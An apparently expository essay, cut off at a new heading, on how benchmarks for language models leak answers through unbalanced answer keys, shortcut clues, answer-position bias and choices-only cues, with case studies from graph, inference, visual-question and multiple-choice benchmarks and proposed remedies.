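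The remedy is to balance yes and no answers within each combination of size, graph type and difficulty level. NLGraph's cycle task appears to be balanced this way across its three levels. Small groups then need more questions, which makes the test longer. Three levels and seven graph types make 21 groups, so a test with 50 questions per group already has 1,050.

Some graph types always give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, so their answers can't be balanced. A star graph, in which every edge meets at one central node, never has a cycle, and a complete graph with three or more nodes always does. Using equal numbers of each would balance the answers overall, but a model could answer correctly just by recognizing the graph type. Xu and colleagues left such types out of the affected tasks. Their cycle questions exclude forests, which by definition have no cycles, and their connectivity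 questions exclude a type of graph that is always connected.

Researchers may analyze a subset of questions that the benchmark's designer didn't plan for, and its answers may be less balanced than those in the full set. Shirai and colleagues also tested their model on 475 yes/no questions from LC-QuAD 2.0, a collection of questions about facts stored as a graph. The most common answer was right for 52.2% of all the questions, but for 61.6% of the 156 that involved no numeric values. Their model scored 64.1% on this subset, well above the untrained version, and they took this as a sign that training on graphs had helped with other questions. The model answered 100 of the 156 questions correctly, while always giving the most common answer would have gotten 96 right.

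Answers can also be unbalanced among questions that require searches of similar length. In the reachability questions used for training, half the answers were yes, but the searches that ended in a no tended to be very short. A model could do well by associating early dead ends with no. Shirai and colleagues therefore built a test with a wider range of search lengths. On the original test, which was balanced only by answer, models adapted with P-Tuning and LoRA had scored almost equally well. On the new test, the P-Tuning model, which trains only a sequence of numbers added to the prompt, fell from 97.8% to 83.0% on depth-first search. The LoRA model, which trains small additions to the model's weights, stayed above 99%.

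### Balancing the worked examples in the prompt

Researchers often put a few solved examples before the question, which is called few-shot prompting. The examples demonstrate the task, but they can also bias the model toward whichever answer is most common among them, even when the test itself has equal numbers of yes and no answers.

If four examples are drawn at random from a generator that produces 82% yes answers, all four answers will be yes 45% of the time, and they will split evenly only 13% of the time. Even with a balanced pool, four random examples split evenly in only 37.5% of prompts and all have the same answer in 12.5%. It is safer to choose the examples so that each answer appears equally often, and to vary their order so that the last answer isn't always yes.

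In GraphQA, a small model called Flan-PaLM 2 XXS averaged 20.8% on questions about whether a graph contains a cycle when given a plain prompt, and 82.6% when the prompt included solved examples. Always answering no scores 16.8% on these graphs and always answering yes scores 83.2%, so the examples may have switched the model from mostly no to mostly yes rather than taught it to find cycles. This explanation is inferred from the totals, and separate scores for graphs with and without a cycle would show whether it is right. If it is, the 62-point gain would have disappeared on a test with equal numbers of yes and no answers.

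The number of examples in a prompt also affects whether the answers can be balanced. Wang and colleagues used four for the cycle and connectivity tasks, which allows two of each answer. Xu and colleagues used five, which can't be split evenly between yes and no. With an odd number, a researcher can give half the prompts an extra yes and the other half an extra no.

Examples split evenly between yes and no can still affect a model's answers in other ways, for instance through the kind of graph they show. To test whether the balance of examples influences the answers, evaluators can run the same questions twice, once with mostly yes examples and once with mostly no examples, and see whether the share of yes responses changes with the examples. This doubles the number of questions to run, but a sample is usually enough to reveal a large effect.

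### Whether recent benchmarks state their ratios

Some newer graph benchmarks include baselines that help readers interpret scores. Shirai and colleagues report the score from always giving the most common answer beside their results on generated graphs. Xu and colleagues give a baseline for each task and difficulty level. Their connectivity baselines are 67.49% on easy, 70.75% on medium and 66.36% on hard, so one answer is clearly more common than the other. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, scored below the baseline at all three levels. Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.5% on easy connectivity questions and 55.5% on easy cycle questions, but the baselines are 67.5% and 50%, so the difference in skill is probably smaller than the difference in scores.

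The 50% baseline for cycles is harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues say it is the expected score from guessing true or false at random, but add that a high proportion of the correct answers are true. If that remark applies to the cycle questions, always answering yes would score more than 50%. A baseline is most useful when reported with the number of yes and no answers.

Xu and colleagues also compared eleven earlier graph benchmarks and found a random baseline in only two, NLGraph and LLM4DyG. They marked eight as having none, including GraphQA, although Fatemi and colleagues reported its label ratios and a majority baseline in part of their results. Later work still doesn't always consider answer balance. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) rates graph benchmarks on the size of their graphs, the complexity and description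 of their tasks, how the model receives the graph, and where the tasks come from, but not on the balance of their answers.

Without the ratio of yes to no answers, even large changes in a score can be hard to interpret. *Improving LLMs' Generalized Reasoning Abilities by Graph Problems* (2025) trained language models on graph problems and tested them on the GraphWiz benchmark. The accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 2B rose from 34.5% to 90.25% on cycles and fell from 77.5% to 68.75% on connectivity. The results table has no majority baseline for either task. If the connectivity questions are balanced, the model lost some of its ability to judge connectivity. If three quarters of the answers are yes, always answering yes would score 75%, little worse than the model did before training, and the fall may mean only that the model answered yes less often.

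## Removing clues that give the answer away in a balanced set

A test with equal numbers of yes and no answers gives no advantage to a model that ignores the question, but a model can still do well by noticing one superficial feature. Suppose the feature occurs in a share a of the yes items and a share b of the no items. A model that says yes whenever it sees the feature, and no otherwise, has an expected accuracy of

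A = ½a + ½(1 − b) = ½ + (a − b)/2.

This is above 50% whenever a is greater than b, and if b is greater, the opposite rule scores above 50%. Such a feature is a shortcut if it predicts the answer without requiring the skill the test should measure. The last digit was a shortcut in the revised prime number test.

### Counting edges instead of finding cycles

In NLGraph's cycle questions, the edges that Wang and colleagues added to make the "yes" items are a clue to the answer. An undirected graph with no cycle and n nodes in c separate pieces has n − c edges, which is at most n − 1. An undirected graph with n nodes and at least n edges must therefore contain a cycle, so a model can answer "yes" for such a graph by counting its nodes and edges.

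How well counting edges works depends on how many edges the program adds and how many pieces the original graph is in. If the original is in one piece, it has n − 1 edges, so one new edge brings it to n and counting gives a perfect score. If the original is in four pieces, it needs four new edges to reach n. Let f be the share of yes graphs with at least n edges. A rule that answers yes when there are at least n edges and no otherwise is never wrong about a no graph, so its expected accuracy is ½ + f/2, or 80% if f is 0.6.

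When the prompt included worked examples, text-davinci-003 may have got some of these questions right by using the length of the edge list relative to the number of nodes as a rough cue. Answer bias alone could not explain its success.

The remedy is to give graphs with and without cycles the same number of nodes and edges. In a graph with n nodes, m edges and c pieces, removing every cycle takes at least m − n + c edge deletions. If two graphs have the same n and m, one can have a cycle and the other none only if they have different numbers of pieces. For example, a path of six nodes has five edges and no cycle. A triangle plus a separate path of three nodes also has six nodes and five edges. Each graph has two nodes with one edge and four nodes with two, so a model has to work out which nodes connect to which to tell them apart. A longer cycle is better than a triangle, because three names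 that keep recurring together are easy to spot.

The one-cycle and two-cycle graphs that Shirai and colleagues used for reachability questions follow the same principle. Every node has the same degree, so any small part of a one-cycle graph looks like a small part of a two-cycle graph, and only a long search can tell the two kinds of graph apart.

Several systems that had done well on ordinary graphs did worse on these. One of them, Graph Tokens, uses a separate network to turn the graph into a sequence of vectors, which the language model receives instead of a list of edges. Its accuracy on depth-first search fell from 95.8% to 70.0%, where guessing would give 50%. When the model also received the list of edges as text, accuracy fell less, from 97.8% to 86.7%.

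Longer searches, as well as missing clues, may have contributed to the falls in accuracy. The cycle graphs had 20 to 120 nodes, which required searches of 10 to 60 steps, while three quarters of the training examples had needed 19 steps or fewer. Accuracy also dropped as the cycles grew. Even the LoRA model, which was nearly perfect on these cycles, got closer to chance on much larger ones, with up to 280 nodes. To separate the two causes, a designer can include short cycles, which remove the clues without requiring a long search.

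### Triangles, chains and cliques

A cycle question can also be easier than it appears because the cycles are short. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* measured the shortest cycle in 1,000 GraphQA instances and found that it almost always had length three and was longer in only 3.2% of cases. A program that looked only for triangles would therefore get about 97% of GraphQA's cycle questions right. Balancing the answers would not reveal this shortcut. Graphs without cycles have no triangles, so the program would get all of those right and its score would rise to about 98%.

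A triangle is a cycle that can be found by looking only at a node's immediate neighbors. MPNN, one of the trained networks, passes information only between neighboring nodes. It scored 99.0% on the cycle questions after 1,000 training examples and 100% after 100,000. On shortest-path questions, which can depend on distant nodes, it scored 66.8% and 72.6% with the same amounts of training. GraphQA's cycle scores are therefore poor evidence that a system can follow a long route. A benchmark meant to test this needs a minimum cycle length.

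Wang and colleagues suspected a different shortcut in NLGraph's connectivity questions. A node with many edges appears often in the text and is also more likely to have a path to any other node, so a model could do well by counting mentions. They built two sets of 120 questions on which that rule fails. In the first, each graph consists of separate chains, and the question is about the two ends of one chain, which are connected even though each has only one edge. In the second, the clique set, each graph consists of densely connected groups, and the question is about two nodes that have many edges but belong to different groups, so no path joins them.

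The results for text-davinci-003 varied with the prompt. The last column gives the average of the two special sets:

| Prompt | Ordinary graphs | Chains (always yes) | Cliques (always no) | Chains and cliques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 74.7% | 51.7% | 60.8% | 56.3% |
| Worked examples | 83.3% | 45.0% | 73.3% | 59.2% |
| Worked examples with reasoning | 85.3% | 40.8% | 85.0% | 62.9% |
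| The same, with five sampled responses combined | 82.7% | 44.2% | 83.3% | 63.8% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 66.0% | 92.5% | 52.5% | 72.5% |

Wang and colleagues report a drop of more than 40% across various settings. Measured as a proportion of the original score, the drop was that large for only three of the five prompts, and only on chains. Scores fell by an average of 23.6 percentage points on chains and 7.4 on cliques, but with the prompt "Let's think step by step" the score on chains rose by 26.5 points.

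Part of this variation is probably answer bias, because the answer is yes for every chain question and no for every clique question. Averaging the two sets removes that effect. Over all five prompts, accuracy was 78.4% on ordinary graphs and 62.9% on the special ones. This supports the suspicion that the model used some shortcut, but it did not rely on mentions alone, or it would have scored close to zero on both the chain and clique sets. The chain questions may also have been harder even without a shortcut, since they always ask about the two nodes farthest apart.

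### Answering from half of the question

People who write test items also leave clues to the answers. In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For SNLI, a large dataset of this kind, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label. The labels are therefore almost perfectly balanced, and always guessing the most common one gives 34.3% accuracy.

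Two groups trained systems that were given only the hypothesis. The score of a system given only part of the question, or none of it, is a question-blind baseline. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reports a score of 67.0% on SNLI for a simple classifier based on words and pairs of adjacent words. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports 69.0% for a neural network. The best system at the time scored 89.3%.

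The clues came from the workers' habits. To write a contradiction, workers often added a word like "nobody" or "never", or described someone as sleeping, which conflicts with almost any activity. "Cat" also signaled contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. To write an entailment, workers replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal" and "instrument". Neutral hypotheses were longer because they often added a reason or purpose. Half of all hypotheses with at least 12 words and punctuation marks in total were neutral. Gururangan and colleagues traced some of these habits to the instructions, where the example entailment included "animals outdoors" and the neutral example ended "to catch a stick".

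Poliak and colleagues tested a network on ten datasets without showing it the premise. It beat the majority baseline on six and gave the most common label every time on the other four. On SPR, one of the six, it scored 86.6%, while the best published result was 80.6%. A stronger system might still have found clues in the four datasets where the network failed. General knowledge can also make a hypothesis more or less plausible, so success without the premise doesn't always mean the wording is at fault. Either way, a score below what a network reaches without the premise is no evidence that a system compares the two sentences.

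### Mirrored items

Using the same text twice with opposite answers can remove clues from that part of an item. Niven and Kao (2019) did this in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* for a task in which a system reads a claim and a reason and chooses the assumption that connects them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

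BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, scored 77% in the best of 20 training runs, close to the 80% average for people without training in the task. Given only the two assumptions, without the claim or the reason, it still reached 71% in its best run. The strongest single clue was the word "not". It appeared in only one of the two assumptions in 64% of the items, and that assumption was the right one 61% of the time. Choosing the assumption with "not" in those items and guessing in the rest would score 57% on the whole dataset but under 52% on the test portion, so BERT must have relied mostly on other clues.

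To make a mirrored item, Niven and Kao copied the original, negated the claim and marked the other assumption as correct. For example, one mirrored item claims that Google is a harmful monopoly even though people can choose not to use it, and the correct assumption is that all other search engines redirect to Google. The test includes both versions. A system that reads only the assumptions picks the same one both times and gets exactly one item right.

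On the mirrored set, BERT averaged 50% and its best run scored 53%. This is the clearest evidence that the 77% did not come from understanding arguments. Niven and Kao also argue that clues account for the whole 77%. They start with the 71% from assumptions alone, then add the gains from reasons (four points) and claims (two points). That sum is less convincing because it combines the best runs of separately trained systems.

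Mirroring does not remove clues that depend on two parts of the item together. In the Google example, a system could get both versions right by picking the assumption containing "not" when the claim contains "not", and the other assumption when it doesn't. Niven and Kao found that training on mirrored items raised scores above chance, which they attribute to patterns shared by claims and assumptions. They avoided the problem by training on the original items, where these patterns are distributed differently. Someone testing a language model can't do this if the model's training data is unknown.

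A large language model may also have learned a shortcut from its general training. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, studied inferences that work in only one direction. For instance, "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" implies "Whiskey contains alcohol", but not the reverse. Swapping the sentences changes the correct answer from yes to no without changing any words. But general expressions such as "contains" tend to be more common than specific ones, so a model can often guess the direction from their frequency.

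LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as likely to accept a false inference when the premise used the rarer expression. They were also about twice as likely to accept one when they judged the hypothesis true regardless of the premise. Rewording a dataset cannot remove these biases from a model, but a designer can balance the items so that each bias gives the wrong answer as often as the right one. McKenna and colleagues found that models scored much lower on items where the biases gave the wrong answer.

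### Paired images

In visual question answering, a system answers a question about a picture. In an early version of the VQA dataset, answering yes to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%, because people had written the questions while looking at the pictures and seldom asked about things that weren't there. To prevent this, the answers to each question have to vary from picture to picture, because a question's wording can still predict its answer when yes and no are equally common overall. The answer was yes for 98% of questions beginning "Is there a clock" and no for 69% of those beginning "Is the man standing".

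*Yin and Yang* (2015) balanced yes/no questions about clipart scenes by having people change a scene so that the answer flipped. It reports that about a fifth of the balanced test set still had no matching scene. Photographs are harder to edit, so *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) used existing ones. A worker saw a question, its answer and 24 photographs similar to the original, and picked one for which the question made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new photograph, and the most common response became its main answer.

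The table shows how systems trained on the original data did on the original and rebuilt sets. It also shows how they did on the rebuilt set after training on a similar amount of rebuilt data. MCB had won the 2016 VQA competition.

| System and questions | Original set | Rebuilt set | Rebuilt set, after new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only, all questions | 48.2% | 41.4% | 41.5% |
| MCB, all questions | 60.4% | 54.2% | 56.1% |
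| MCB, yes/no questions | 81.2% | 70.4% | 74.9% |
| HieCoAtt, yes/no questions | 80.0% | 67.6% | 70.9% |

The loss of clues is probably the main reason scores fell on the rebuilt set, because a system given no pictures lost 6.8 points, slightly more than MCB's 6.1. The similar photographs could also have made the images harder to interpret. MCB recovered part of its loss after training on the paired photographs, where the answer depended more on the image.

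The pairing was incomplete because workers could find no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions, such as those asking for the color of a banana. In about 9% of cases, the new photograph turned out to have the same answer as the old one. On the yes/no questions in the new test set, a system that always answered yes still scored 61.2%, and one that read only the question scored 67.0%. Pairs also let researchers check whether a system answers correctly for both images. HieCoAtt, trained on the original data, gave the same answer to both images in 59.9% of pairs.

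### Filtering out the items that a weak classifier solves

A designer can also remove clues by filtering, which, unlike pairing, does not require knowing how to change an item's answer. The designer takes a classifier that cannot solve the task properly, such as one that reads only the hypothesis, and trains it on one part of the data. The designer then tests it on the rest and removes the items it gets right. In adversarial filtering, the designer repeats this with newly trained classifiers, often replacing the removed items with new ones, until the classifiers no longer do well.

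Gururangan and colleagues split SNLI's test set with a single round of filtering. They labeled the items that their hypothesis-only classifier got right as easy and the others as hard. DIIN, one of the best systems of the time, scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that much of such systems' success came from clues in the hypothesis.

The hard items are a biased sample, though. A classifier choosing among three labels gets a third of the items right by chance, but it scores zero on the hard set because that set contains only items it got wrong. Removing about three quarters of the items it got right, or half of the whole test, would be enough to lower this classifier's accuracy from 67% to 33%. Removing all the items it got right reverses the clues. If a dataset loses every contradiction that contains "no", the word will then appear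 mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, which Gururangan and colleagues point out is a new clue.

Filtering also tunes the test against one kind of model. Suppose a filter removes every item on which a certain clue works, leaving a balanced yes/no test, and two models can each solve 40% of the remaining items. On the rest, one model relies on the clue and is always wrong, while the other guesses at random. The first scores 40% and the second about 70%, although they are equally skilled. A third model might rely on a clue that the filter never found, and its score would stay too high. Filtering with several very different classifiers makes the result depend less on any one of them, and stopping once their accuracy falls to chance keeps the clue from predicting the wrong answer.

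Filtering can also remove useful items. A test of inference should include steps such as inferring "animal" from "dog", even if the word "animal" often signals entailment. Gururangan and colleagues therefore suggest balancing clues across the labels instead of deleting every item that contains one.

### Matching items on several features at once

Designers can, in principle, easily balance a clue they can measure. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, tried this with simple logic problems. Each problem lists facts and if-then rules and asks whether a statement follows from them. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so problems with more rules are more likely to have the answer yes. In one randomly generated dataset, the answer was yes for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80.

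To remove this clue, the researchers grouped the problems by number of rules and discarded the surplus answer within each group. Doing only this would have left 6,822 problems with 38 rules but just 339 with 80. They therefore generated extra problems, so that each number of rules kept its original share of the dataset. If a share p of the problems in a group have the more common answer, keeping the group at full size requires generating

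k = 1 / (2(1 − p))

times as many problems. For p = 0.927, k is about 7.

BERT had been using the number of rules as a clue to the answer. When trained on the original data, it scored 95.5% on similar problems that required six steps of reasoning, but 88.3% on six-step problems where the number of rules no longer predicted the answer. Training on data matched to remove this clue also improved accuracy on problems from a different generator, from 57.3% to 68.1% at six steps.

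Matching on several features quickly increases the number of problems that must be generated, because together the features predict the answer better than any one of them does. Among problems with 15 facts, 90.8% had the same answer, so balancing the answers requires generating about 5.5 times as many problems. Restricting these to a narrow range of average rule length raised the share to 97.5% and the multiple to 20. With exactly 58 rules as well, the figures were 99.1% and 55.6. These figures are for one combination of values, and others could require even more problems. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such clues together is computationally infeasible, partly because nobody can list them all.

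This argument is strong for training data but weaker for test sets, which can be much smaller. The dataset had 560,000 problems, so a factor of 55.6 means generating about 31 million. A test of 1,000 problems would need about 56,000, which would take roughly 12 minutes at the speed reported for a 40-core machine. But 1,000 problems are too few to cover every combination of several features.

The calculation also assumes that the designer generates problems at random and discards most of them. Constructing the items deliberately, as with the one-cycle and two-cycle graphs, can match several features without discarding so many. Sometimes no matching graph exists. Every undirected graph with at least as many edges as nodes contains a cycle, so p = 1 and sampling will never produce a matching "no" graph. The designer has to leave such graphs out or accept that counting edges will solve them.

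Removing known clues leaves the ones nobody has thought of, and a second generator can help to reveal them. Zhang and colleagues built one generator that produced the rules first and then computed the answers, and another that produced the answers first and then generated rules to fit. Both could produce any problem of the permitted kind. BERT trained on a mixture of the two scored 95.6% on new six-step problems from that mixture, but only 55.2% after a small change to the second generator. The network was large enough for the task, because the researchers had also set BERT's parameters by hand so that it solved every problem in this range. The trained model had learned patterns that worked only for the generators it was trained on.

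## Multiple-choice and agent tests that can be passed without the question

A multiple-choice question always shows the model the right answer alongside wrong options, called distractors. This makes grading simple, but the right option may appear in one position more often than in the others, and its wording may set it apart from the distractors. Either clue can help a model score points on a question it hasn't understood or even seen.

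### Where the right option sits

One school science item asks what type of energy a radiator gives off, and offers heat, light, solar and electrical as options A to D. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, correctly answered A. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) then rotated the options so that heat moved to B, C and D in turn, and the model answered A every time. It was therefore right in one of the four orders, which is no better than guessing, though a test using only the original order would have suggested that it knew the answer. The model did have some knowledge of the answer, since heat still received 32% to 44% of its probability in the three orders it got wrong. The option at A received the rest.

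Models differ in which answer position they prefer. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) attributes the preference mainly to the letters themselves and only partly to the order of the options. Later results are less clear. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) replaced the letters A to D with Cyrillic letters or digits, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still chose the first option only 9% to 10% of the time. It chose the last option 31% of the time with digits and 48% with Cyrillic letters. Sonnet favored the last option, but in *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of video questions, models chose the last option too rarely in 21 of 22 combinations of model and benchmark. The strongest models in that study no longer favored the first option.

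The answer key of a multiple-choice test can be as unbalanced as that of the all-prime test. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluation is All You Need* that some open-source evaluation programs for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, always put the right answer at A. Moving it to another position changed the scores of the reasoning models they tested by more than five points in most cases, and the models did best when it was at A.

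Answer keys can also be unbalanced when a language model writes the questions. According to *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to put the right answer at B, and nearly every model put it at D too rarely. A designer who uses such questions needs to shuffle the options.

### One set of questions with the answer in four places

Ovcharov also measured how much the right answer's position matters when the items stay the same, using 400 items from Ukraine's examination for appeal court judges. Three models saw the four options without the question, with the right answer placed at A, B, C and D in turn.

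Sonnet 4.6 was right on 12.2% of the items when the correct answer was at A and on 65.0% when it was at D. Because the answer key is balanced, a model that ignored the content of the options would average 25% across the four positions. A higher average means that the content influenced the model.

| Model | Gap between best and worst position | Sum of the four accuracies | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
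| Nova Pro | 18.0 points | 108.5% | 27.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.8 points | 142.7% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 points | 200.9% | 50.2% |

Nova Pro, an Amazon model, clearly preferred some positions, but its average was too close to 25% to distinguish from guessing. GPT-5.6 had almost no preference and still chose the right option half the time without seeing the question. Shuffling the options cannot fix that, because the clue is in the option itself. The gap for Sonnet would probably be smaller if it had seen the questions, since position is likely to influence a model more when it has little other information.

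### Balancing, shuffling and asking more than once

The control that needs the least computation is to put the right answer in each position equally often and ask each question once. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved each question's right answer through all four positions and found that some models avoided D. The benchmark's original answer key was roughly balanced, and scores from a single run were very close to the average over the four positions.

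Accuracy at each answer position is worth reporting separately for each model. *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark on antibodies, balances correct answers across positions and reports no strong preference for any position, but it pools the results of nine models. If one model favored A and another favored D, these preferences could cancel out in the pooled results.

Asking each question with its options in several orders gives a more precise result. With k options, k rotations put every option in every position once. Trying every possible order takes k! calls, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to k.

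| Method | Calls per question, 4 options | Calls per question, 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| One random order | 1 | 10 options still need only 1 |
| Every rotation | 4 | 10 |
| Every possible order | 24 | 3,628,800 |

For 1,000 four-option questions, testing every rotation of the options takes 4,000 calls, and testing every order takes 24,000. Rotations cancel a preference for a position, but they leave most options next to the same neighbors, so they can miss effects of the options' relative order.

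The two common ways to score the rotations are to average accuracy over all four and to count an item only when all four answers are right. Suppose a model solves 40% of the items and makes a new random guess on the others in each rotation. Its expected score is 55% with averaging. Under the stricter rule it is 40.2%, because a guesser gets all four right only once in 256 attempts. The strict rule removes nearly all the lucky guesses, but it also lowers scores for occasional mistakes. A model that answers an item correctly 95% of the time, independently in each order, gets all four right only 81% of the time.

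Developers can also improve a system by asking each question with the answer options in several orders. The system in *PageRecall* (2026) chose D for 22 of 50 questions, so its developers asked each question in three orders and took the majority answer. Four answers changed, and accuracy rose from 84% to 92%. A comparison with a system that answers each question once should mention the extra model calls.

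Training can also even out a model's choice of letters, which may raise its score without making it better at the task. *WOVEN* (2026), a method for training models on images, trained with every order of the options and penalized uneven use of the letters. It therefore rescored its models in a way that gave no credit for a letter preference, and the gains remained statistically significant.

### How TruthfulQA's options gave away the answer

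In a choices-only test, a model sees the answer options but not the question. It is the multiple-choice version of the hypothesis-only baselines for sentence pairs. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) reports that models given only the options beat the majority baseline in 11 of 12 cases, and recommends publishing the choices-only score alongside the ordinary one.

TruthfulQA, a 2021 benchmark, has 817 questions that test whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its original multiple-choice version gives one right answer and several wrong ones for each question. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2025) and Mark Kurzeja showed how two simple rules could beat this version.

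One rule eliminates any option that would make another option true as well. In a question about the song "Puff the Magic Dragon", two of the options are that it is about smoking weed and that it is about smoking marijuana. Only one option can be right, so both must be wrong. The other rule is to pick the odd one out. On a sample of 256 questions, that rule alone scored 73%, against 22.4% for random guessing. A person who applied both rules perfectly would score 79.6%, although Turner cautions that this may be slightly too high because of a labeling error. A program that used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, to apply the rules scored 66.6%.

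Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), who maintain the benchmark, explain the flaw in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. They had written many of the wrong answers as paraphrases of one another to help grade free responses, and the paraphrases stood out when used as options in the same question. The new version has only one right and one wrong option per question. The maintainers picked the wrong options by hand to express the misconception and, where possible, to match the right ones in length and format.

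They also argue that models had not exploited the flaw much, because nearly all models scored higher on the new version and the two sets of scores were closely correlated. The higher scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because a guess between the new version's two options is right half the time. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses on the rest should score about 69% on the old version and 80% on the new one. Even if it used the odd-one-out rule on half of the questions it didn't know, and the rule worked as well there as elsewhere, it would score about 79% on the old version, which is still below its score on the new one, so the comparison rules out only heavy use of the rule.

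The new version of TruthfulQA has its own clues to the right answer. *Judging by the cover*, an audit of the benchmark's answers, found that 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. Pairing the options doesn't remove this difference.

### Choices-only scores on other benchmarks

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how well a model could tell right options from wrong ones when it was trained and tested without the questions. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on the options from part of each dataset and tested it on other items. The last column gives the model's improvement over chance as a share of the gap between chance and a perfect score.

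| Benchmark | Chance | Options only | Part of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA, new version | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 25% | 87% | 83% |
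| GoldenSwag (cleaned-up HellaSwag) | 25% | 93% | 91% |

Several of these benchmarks were meant to improve on earlier ones. MMLU-Pro raised the number of options from four to ten, with GPT-4 Turbo writing the extra wrong options. This lowered the score expected from random guessing but made the right option easier to pick out. Models prompted with only the options were less accurate on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, the benchmark it was filtered from, but a trained model was more accurate.

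In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used language models to check benchmarks against rules for writing exam questions, and found some likely reasons. A repair can remove the clue its designer had in mind but add another. In GoldenSwag, large differences in length between options became less common, but grammatical mismatches rose from 68% to 79% of items. In MMLU-Pro, 17% of items had implausible distractors, compared with 7% in MMLU.

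Training makes the clues easier to use. Without training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% when shown only MMLU-Pro's options, which is more than twice chance but far below the 41% it scored with training. Chandak and colleagues point out that a model that can see the question does not necessarily use these clues.

Their solution is to stop showing the options. In this method, called matching, a model answers in its own words and another model compares the response with the reference answer. On difficult problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, they measured how well several grading methods agreed with a program that checks mathematical answers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Multiple choice scored 0.26, mostly because it gave models credit for answers they couldn't produce themselves. Matching scored 0.97 with a very small model as the grader. Removing the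 options also removes clues from their position and wording, but it works only if the question is specific enough without them, unlike "Which of the following is the most effective?"

### Dangerous knowledge and the longest option

Clues in the options matter even more when researchers want a low score. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions on biology related to weapons, and researchers use it to check whether safeguards have removed such knowledge from a model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that picking the longest option scores 46%. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) had reported 42%, and a different way of counting length could explain the gap. Either way, a model that knows nothing about the subject could score far above the 25% expected from guessing, so a successful safeguard might look like a failure.

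O'Brien and colleagues then gave only the options to three larger models. All three chose the right answer to 405 questions, or 31.8%. If they had guessed independently, all three would have been right on about 20. The researchers set the 405 questions aside and used the other 868 as a more robust test.

Designers can also rewrite the options, but a strict rule may create a new clue. The question-writing instructions in *OmniReasoner* (2026) require the right option to be neither the longest nor the shortest. If every four-option item followed this rule and all the lengths differed, anyone who knew the rule could discard two options and score 50% by guessing. *MedQA-MM* (2026) prompts GPT-5.4 to make at least one distractor longer whenever the right option is the longest. If this worked on every such item, test takers could rule out the longest option. It is safer to let the right option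 be the longest in about 1/k of the items with k options, as it would be by chance.

*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) recommends writing all the options in the same way, with the same author and sources. This prevents the difference in style that arises when an expert writes the right answer and a model writes the wrong ones.

Some clues to the answer can't be found by a simple rule such as picking the longest option. In Ovcharov's Ukrainian examination, the longest option was right only 27.8% of the time. But one item asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and its options include "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the law can recognize the first as a legal phrase without reading the question.

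Ovcharov tried to remove such items with a filter. It gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options of each of the 11,990 items, in eight random orders, and removed an item if Haiku chose correctly at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku's choices-only accuracy was 20.4%, below chance. GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, scored 51.5%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%. The filter had therefore left many items that stronger models could answer from the options alone.

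Favoring one answer position would have earned either model only about 25%, so it does not explain these two scores. The models are also unlikely to have relied on memory of the published examination. When asked to fill in a missing distractor, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced it almost word for word in 8.6% of cases, but it was no better at choosing the right option on those items.

The format of the options seems to matter more than the subject. On LEXam, another set of law questions, the same test gave a score at chance. LEXam's options are references such as "i and iii", which mean nothing without the statements in the question.

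### Whether a high choices-only score means cheating

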